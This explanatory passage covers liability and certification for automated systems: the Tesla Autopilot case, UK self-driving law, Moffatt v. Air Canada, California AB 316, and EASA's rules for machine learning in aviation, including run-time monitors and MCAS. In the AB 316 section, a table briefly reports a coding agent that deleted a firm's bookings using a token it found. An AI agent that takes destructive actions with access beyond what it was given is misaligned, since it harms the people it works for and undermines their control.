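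Tesla now argues that the jury should not have heard about the search for the data. The argument has some merit, because losing data in 2019 does not make a car's design defective. But Tesla would have avoided the dispute if it had found the data when the plaintiffs first asked.

The plaintiffs waited five and a half years for a record that Tesla received within moments, and they might never have got it if the police had thrown the computers away. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that he could not extract the data from a car that crashed today, because Tesla has tightened access. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), a lawyer advises Tesla owners to have their insurer keep a wrecked car until they know what happened.

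The party that may have to pay for an accident should not hold the only accessible record of it. A regulator could require manufacturers to automatically send a copy of each snapshot to an independent body.

### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act

The UK has tried to settle in advance who is responsible when a self-driving car crashes. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how it drives.

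The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, they generally cannot be prosecuted for how it drives, such as for speeding or running a red light. They must still insure the car and take over when it gives them a proper warning. If the car drives badly, the regulator can fine the company or suspend the authorisation. The company also commits a crime if it withholds certain safety information.

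Compensation works differently under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. When an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The insurer, not the victim, therefore has to prove that the software was defective or spend years looking for a snapshot.

The Act would not have protected McGee. Autopilot needed constant monitoring, so it could not have qualified as self-driving, and he would have remained responsible as the driver. The Act deals with Level 2 systems mainly through its marketing rules, which make it an offence to mislead people into thinking that an unauthorised car can drive itself. The name "Autopilot" could breach those rules.

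This is clearer than dividing fault after a crash, but liability is still hard to assign when the car asks its user to take over. If the user responds slowly, a court may have to decide whether the warning was clear and early enough.

Most of the scheme depends on detailed regulations. In June 2025, the government said it planned to allow pilots of self-driving taxis and buses from spring 2026 and to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, private motorists cannot yet rely on the new immunity.

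### Businesses that blame their software

Tesla argued that its system was not autonomous enough to be responsible. Air Canada tried to argue the opposite about its chatbot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024.

After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. But the airline did not give the discount after travel, as another page of its website explained. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him.

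The tribunal understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called it a "remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether the information came from a fixed page or a chatbot, and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so it ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

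The decision does not bind other courts, and the case was simple because the airline ran the chatbot and nobody else had contributed to the mistake. But its reasoning would apply equally to a retailer whose agent promised a customer a refund.

California has put a similar principle into law. Since January 2026, Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316) has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system autonomously caused the alleged harm.

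AB 316 removes one defence but does not make anyone automatically liable. The injured person still has to prove the rest of the case, and the defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or blame someone else. The same would apply if a car rental firm sued in California after a coding agent deleted its bookings, as happened to PocketOS's customers.

| Defence | Does AB 316 allow it? |
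|---|---|
| "The agent deleted the data on its own" | No |
| "The firm had already lost those bookings, so the deletion did no harm" | Yes, as a dispute about causation |
| "Another company left a powerful token where the agent could find it" | Yes, as an argument about someone else's fault |
| "Nobody could have foreseen that the agent would use the token" | Yes, but Anthropic had already reported a model doing something similar |

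AB 316 would not have changed the Tesla case, since Tesla blamed the driver and not the car. It also would not prevent a company from attributing an outage to "user error", as Amazon did. It may even encourage companies to blame the nearest employee or customer, turning that person into what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The best protection is for a court to examine how much control each party actually had, as the Miami jury had to do.

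Courts will also have to separate the banned defence, that an agent acted autonomously, from the permitted one, that nobody could have foreseen what it would do. A company could drop the first and argue the second, which is close to Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap. A court could reply that even if the company did not foresee the particular mistake, it knew that agents make mistakes and chose what this one could access.

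## Certifying machine learning in aircraft

Aviation regulators examine an aircraft's software before it carries passengers, whereas a jury examined Tesla's Autopilot six years after a fatal crash. The regulators expect the manufacturer to show what every part of the software is for. Nobody can do that for each number in a neural network, so the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing separate rules for machine learning. For now, its 2024 guidance excludes learned models from the functions whose failure would be most dangerous.

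### How regulators approve aircraft software

A manufacturer starts by working out what would happen if each function failed. The worse the result, the rarer the failure must be and the more checking the software needs.

| Failure class | Typical effect | Target: at most one per | Software level | Failure-free hours needed to prove it by testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, many deaths | 1 billion flight hours | A | 3 billion |
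| Hazardous | A few deaths or serious injuries | 10 million flight hours | B | 30 million |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, perhaps injuries | 100,000 flight hours | C | 300,000 |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | No strict figure | D | – |
| No safety effect | None | None | E | – |

The target of one in a billion comes from old accident records. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has around 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the risk equally:

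1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

They also require that no single fault can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the fault is.

The last column of the table uses the same 3/n rule as the 250 prescription renewals in Utah. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years to complete three billion hours, so no manufacturer can prove by testing that it has met the top target. Regulators therefore judge software largely by how the manufacturer developed it.

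The usual standard for this is DO-178C, which sets 71 objectives for Level A software and 26 for Level D. At the higher levels, developers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. For example, a requirement might say that an alarm must sound if the aircraft is below 500 feet with its wheels up. An engineer writes a line of code that checks both conditions and links it to the requirement. At Level A, testers must show that each condition can change the result by itself, which takes three tests:

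| Height | Wheels | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| 400 feet | Up | Alarm |
| 600 feet | Up | Silence |
| 400 feet | Down | Silence |

Engineers can follow the links in both directions, to find requirements they forgot to implement and to find code that traces to no requirement and may make the aircraft do something nobody asked for.

### Why a neural network breaks the trace

Suppose the manufacturer also wants software that finds the runway in a camera image. Nobody can write a rule for what a runway looks like in pixels, so engineers train a neural network on labelled pictures. The network might have five million weights, and the requirement "find the runway from three miles away" applies to all of them together. No engineer can say what weight 41,207 is for, or what would go wrong if it were 0.31 instead of 0.29. Retraining on a few more pictures could change every weight.

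*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes this as a gap in the certification process. The program that runs the network is easy to trace, but it mostly multiplies and adds. Testers could run nearly every line of it on a picture of a cow without learning whether the network recognises runways.

Machine learning is easier to certify under existing standards when it performs less dangerous functions. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) argues that a low-criticality system could meet all the objectives of these standards if its developers follow certain practices. That is plausible for Level D, where DO-178C does not require developers to trace individual lines of code or measure how much of the code their tests exercise. For more critical systems, *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based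 Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) argues that the existing standards are insufficient because data determine the software's behaviour more than written requirements do.

### EASA's levels of AI

In a concept paper of March 2024, EASA classified AI by how much authority it takes from the person using it.

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Improves the information a person sees | A clearer display of nearby aircraft |
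| 1B | Helps a person choose | Suggesting the best airport for a diversion |
| 2A | Carries out tasks under a fixed division of work | Configuring the aircraft for landing |
| 2B | Shares tasks with a person and changes the division as they go | A virtual co-pilot in a single-pilot aircraft |
| 3A | Acts alone, though a person can override it | Drones, with one person on the ground managing several |
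| 3B | Acts with nobody supervising | A fully autonomous flight |

EASA (2026) adds a Level 0, for AI that collects and analyses information without any link to a decision.

At Level 2 the pilot stays accountable, even when the AI selects and carries out an action. A pilot without the time and information to overrule the AI could be in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. EASA accepts that Level 3 would require rethinking who is accountable.

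A system's AI level is separate from its software level. A Level 1 AI system that only displays information could still be dangerous if the information is wrong. In the 2024 paper, EASA says it will initially accept learned components only at software Level C or below, and only at Level D if they learned from unlabelled data. The model must also be frozen at approval, as IDx-DR was, so it cannot learn in flight.

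### Learning assurance

EASA's replacement for the missing trace is learning assurance. Developers still write requirements for the system, but they then have to justify the data and the training instead of each line of code. For the runway finder, the main steps would be:

1. Define the conditions in which the network must work, such as daylight, visibility of at least five kilometres and paved runways.
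2. Collect pictures that cover those conditions, and record where each one came from and who labelled it.
3. Divide the pictures into separate sets for training the network, adjusting it and testing it.
4. Train the network, then test it on pictures it has never seen, including difficult ones.
5. Install it on the aircraft's computer and test it again, because the conversion can change its behaviour.

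The second step is difficult when the test data include few examples of a condition. If only 20 of 10,000 test pictures show a runway at dusk, a model could get all 20 right and still have an error rate of about 14% at dusk. The developers would need to add more dusk pictures or exclude dusk from the approved conditions.

EASA also wants the system to check in flight that its inputs are within the approved conditions and to indicate its confidence in its output. If snow covers the runway and the training data contained no snow, the system should detect the difference and warn the crew. Like any deferral to a human, this fails if the network has high confidence in a wrong output.

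Learning assurance gives weaker evidence than tracing code to requirements. A reviewer can use a trace to confirm that the wheels-up alarm has no unrequested functions, but testing a neural network can only show that it did well on the images in the test set.

### Explanations for engineers and for crews

EASA separates the explanations that engineers need from those that pilots need. Engineers, regulators and accident investigators want detail about how inputs lead to outputs, and have weeks to study it. For example, they might use a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that most affected the result. If the map highlights a row of hangars instead of the runway, the network may have learned to rely on the wrong features.

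Under the guidance, explanations must be clear, relevant and well timed, with less detail when time is short. A pilot on final approach, for example, cannot study a saliency map. If an AI system is about to lower the landing gear, it should alert the crew first, because this changes how the aircraft flies. In an emergency, the explanation may have to come afterwards, and pilots would then depend on their training in how the system behaves.

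The system must also record enough data to reconstruct its inputs, outputs and interactions with the crew, in memory that can survive a crash. Official safety investigators use these records to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. This arrangement is better than the one in the Tesla case.

### The rules in late 2026

The AI Act largely leaves aircraft to aviation law. EASA first proposed equivalent rules in NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment published on 10 November 2025. According to EASA, the notice contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which should keep safety at its current level and could later extend to other areas of aviation. The public had three months to comment. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes the notice as the first of two stages.

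The specifications were still a proposal in September 2026. That month, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency was moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) says the new draft of its concept paper, published in June, covers Level 3 and reinforcement learning for the first time. Comments on the draft closed on 12 August. The current phase of the work runs until 2027, according to *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* (Waller).

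The industry's own standard is late. Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are writing ED-324/ARP6983, which would tell manufacturers how to develop and certify systems that use machine learning. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026, but the annual report that EUROCAE (2026) issued that June still lists it as under development. Supporting material, including a report on reinforcement learning, is due in mid-2027, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114*.

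A manufacturer can apply for approval before all this is finished, using the concept paper to see what evidence EASA is likely to want. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expects EASA to first approve systems that warn of a runway overrun, then ones that detect other aircraft.

### Run-time assurance

A manufacturer can also limit the harm a learned model can do without proving that the model is right. In run-time assurance, a small conventional program called the monitor checks whether the aircraft is about to leave its safe envelope, a set of limits on quantities such as height and speed. If it is, the monitor disconnects the model and gives control to a simple backup. Like the action contracts in the enterprise system, this restricts what the model can do, however it produces its outputs.

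Suppose a neural network flies a survey drone along a pipeline and chooses the height that gives the best pictures. The drone must never go above 120 metres. It would be too late to act at 120 metres, because a climbing drone cannot stop at once. The monitor therefore calculates the highest point the drone could reach if the backup took over now:

Peak = h + e + vt + v²/2a

Here h is the measured height, e is the altimeter's largest possible error, v is the fastest climb speed the drone could reach before the backup acts, and t is the longest delay before it acts. During the delay, the drone rises by at most vt. The backup then slows the climb at a rate a. Stopping the climb takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the drone rises by another v²/(2a).

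If the altimeter is accurate to 2 metres, the delay is half a second and the backup slows the climb by 2 metres per second every second, the results are:

| Measured height | Fastest possible climb | Highest possible peak | Who flies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 m | 4 m/s | 110 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 118 m | The network |
| 110 m | 6 m/s | 110 + 2 + 3 + 9 = 124 m | The backup |
| 117 m | 1 m/s | 117 + 2 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 119.75 m | The network |

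The monitor must switch before the peak reaches 120 metres, early enough to allow for the time until its next check. If it does that and the other assumptions hold, the drone stays below the limit even if the network produces nonsense. Engineers can trace and test the formula under DO-178C, which they cannot do for the network.

The combination can be far more reliable than the network. If the network would break the limit once in 1,000 flight hours, and the monitor or backup fails once in every million times the drone needs it, the drone breaks the limit once in a billion hours:

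1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/1,000,000,000

But this multiplication is valid only if the failures are unrelated. Suppose the network and the monitor share an altimeter that reads 30 metres too low once in 100,000 hours. Both would then receive a reading of 100 metres when the drone was at 130. The drone could break the limit once in 100,000 hours, 10,000 times the calculated rate.

The monitor also misses every danger its envelope leaves out, so it would let the drone hit a crane at 90 metres or photograph the wrong pipeline. The backup can be dangerous too, because levelling off is safe in open sky but not in front of a rising hillside.

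This method suits limits that a simple program can measure. It is less useful for the runway finder, because no short formula can determine whether a picture contains a runway. A monitor could compare the network's answer with the runway's position on a satellite-navigation map, but the comparison would fail if the map or the satellite signal was wrong.

EASA's concept paper lists real-time monitoring with a traditional backup as one way to reduce the risk that remains when a company cannot fully explain or assure its model. The company still has to carry out the ordinary safety assessment, during which someone should notice the crane.

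### MCAS

Boeing's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people, although it contained no machine learning. Boeing added it to the 737 MAX because the aircraft's large, forward-mounted engines changed how it handled when the nose was high. When MCAS read too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air, it moved part of the tail to push the nose down, without any action by the pilots.

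The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the sensor in use read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down and the pilots brought it back up more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019 after another false reading.

Describing MCAS to pilots could not fully make up for its design. Boeing had left the system out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew had no way to know what they were fighting. After that crash, Boeing sent airlines instructions for dealing with the fault. The Ethiopian Airlines crew followed some of them and switched off the electric motor that moves the tail surface, but they were flying too fast to turn the surface back by hand.

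Tracing requirements to code would not have caught the problem, because the software did what Boeing had specified. The error came earlier, in the safety assessment. Boeing rated a false activation in normal flight as major instead of catastrophic because it assumed pilots would recognise it and respond correctly within seconds. Under that rating, relying on a single sensor was acceptable.

Before the aircraft could fly again, regulators made Boeing change MCAS so that it compared readings from the two sensors, activated only once each time the angle became too steep, and could always be overpowered by the pilots. These limits work much like a safe envelope. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the US regulator about MCAS. Prosecutors charged one of them, but a jury acquitted him in 2022.

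### Garmin's Autoland

Autoland, made by the avionics company Garmin, takes far more control than MCAS did, but only in an emergency. It takes over all the flying, chooses an airport, lands and stops the aircraft. It too is conventional software. The citation for an award Autoland won in 2020, quoted in King Air Magazine, describes it as the first certified autonomous system of its kind.

Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop, lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet over Colorado. The system activated automatically and landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, and nobody was hurt. Two pilots and no passengers were aboard, according to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025). The FAA said the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control.

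FLYING's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* reports that both pilots were conscious and decided to let the system continue because the flying conditions were difficult. Early reports, including AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation*, said that the pilot had become incapacitated, probably because Autoland's automatic radio message announces this, which the system could not verify. In *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (Thurber, 2025), the aircraft's operator praises the pilots' judgement.

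| | MCAS before the crashes | Autoland |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Push the nose down at steep angles | Land the aircraft in an emergency |
| When it acts | During manual flight, without announcing itself | After someone presses a button, or automatically in an emergency |
| What people aboard know | Nothing about it in the pilots' manual | Screens and spoken messages describe what it is doing |
| How pilots stop it | Switch off the tail motor, if they recognise the fault | Disconnect the autopilot |

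One successful landing is weak evidence of reliability. It is statistically compatible with a success rate as low as 5%, so confidence in Autoland has to come mainly from the tests before certification. The flight is better evidence about supervision, because the pilots knew what the system was doing and could leave it on or take over. Autoland is also easier to justify than MCAS because, if the pilots are unconscious, even an imperfect automatic landing is much better than none.

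### Do these methods keep useful systems out?

Developers can object that aviation loses the benefits of learned models by demanding a kind of proof the models cannot give. EASA accepts that some AI applications bring safety improvements that conventional methods cannot. A camera that recognises a small aircraft with no transponder (the device that reports an aircraft's position) might prevent a collision. If approval takes five more years, collisions that the camera would have prevented may happen in the meantime. Digital Watch's *EU aviation regulator opens debate on AI oversight and safety* adds that compliance may require significant investment, which is harder for a small company to afford.

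The problem also exists outside Europe. A US report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), describes great potential for AI in flight control and collision avoidance, but also uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

EASA replies that the amount of evidence should match the risk. For example, a tool may need no special approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output. The limit at Level C also allows many systems that warn or advise, and EASA intends to revisit it with experience. There is a statistical case for this limit. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year could complete the 300,000 failure-free hours required for major failures in one year. They would need 100 years for hazardous failures and 10,000 years for catastrophic ones.

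This reply is convincing for systems that control the aircraft directly. It is weaker for advisory systems, since a manufacturer may give one a low rating by assuming that the pilot will notice its mistakes. Boeing made the same assumption about MCAS. Automation bias makes this assumption riskier as the system improves, because a pilot who has seen 1,000 correct warnings may stop looking out of the window. EASA tells regulators to ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal conditions. Manufacturers should have to answer with tests on ordinary pilots who do not know that a failure is coming.

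Pilots' associations would set a stricter limit. ECA and IFALPA's *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025) says that AI must support pilots and never replace them, and that humans must keep full control in all operations. Taken literally, this would rule out Autoland when the pilots are unconscious. A better test is whether flights are safer with the system than without it. For a learned traffic detector, this means comparing the collisions it prevents with those it causes by distracting or misleading the crew.
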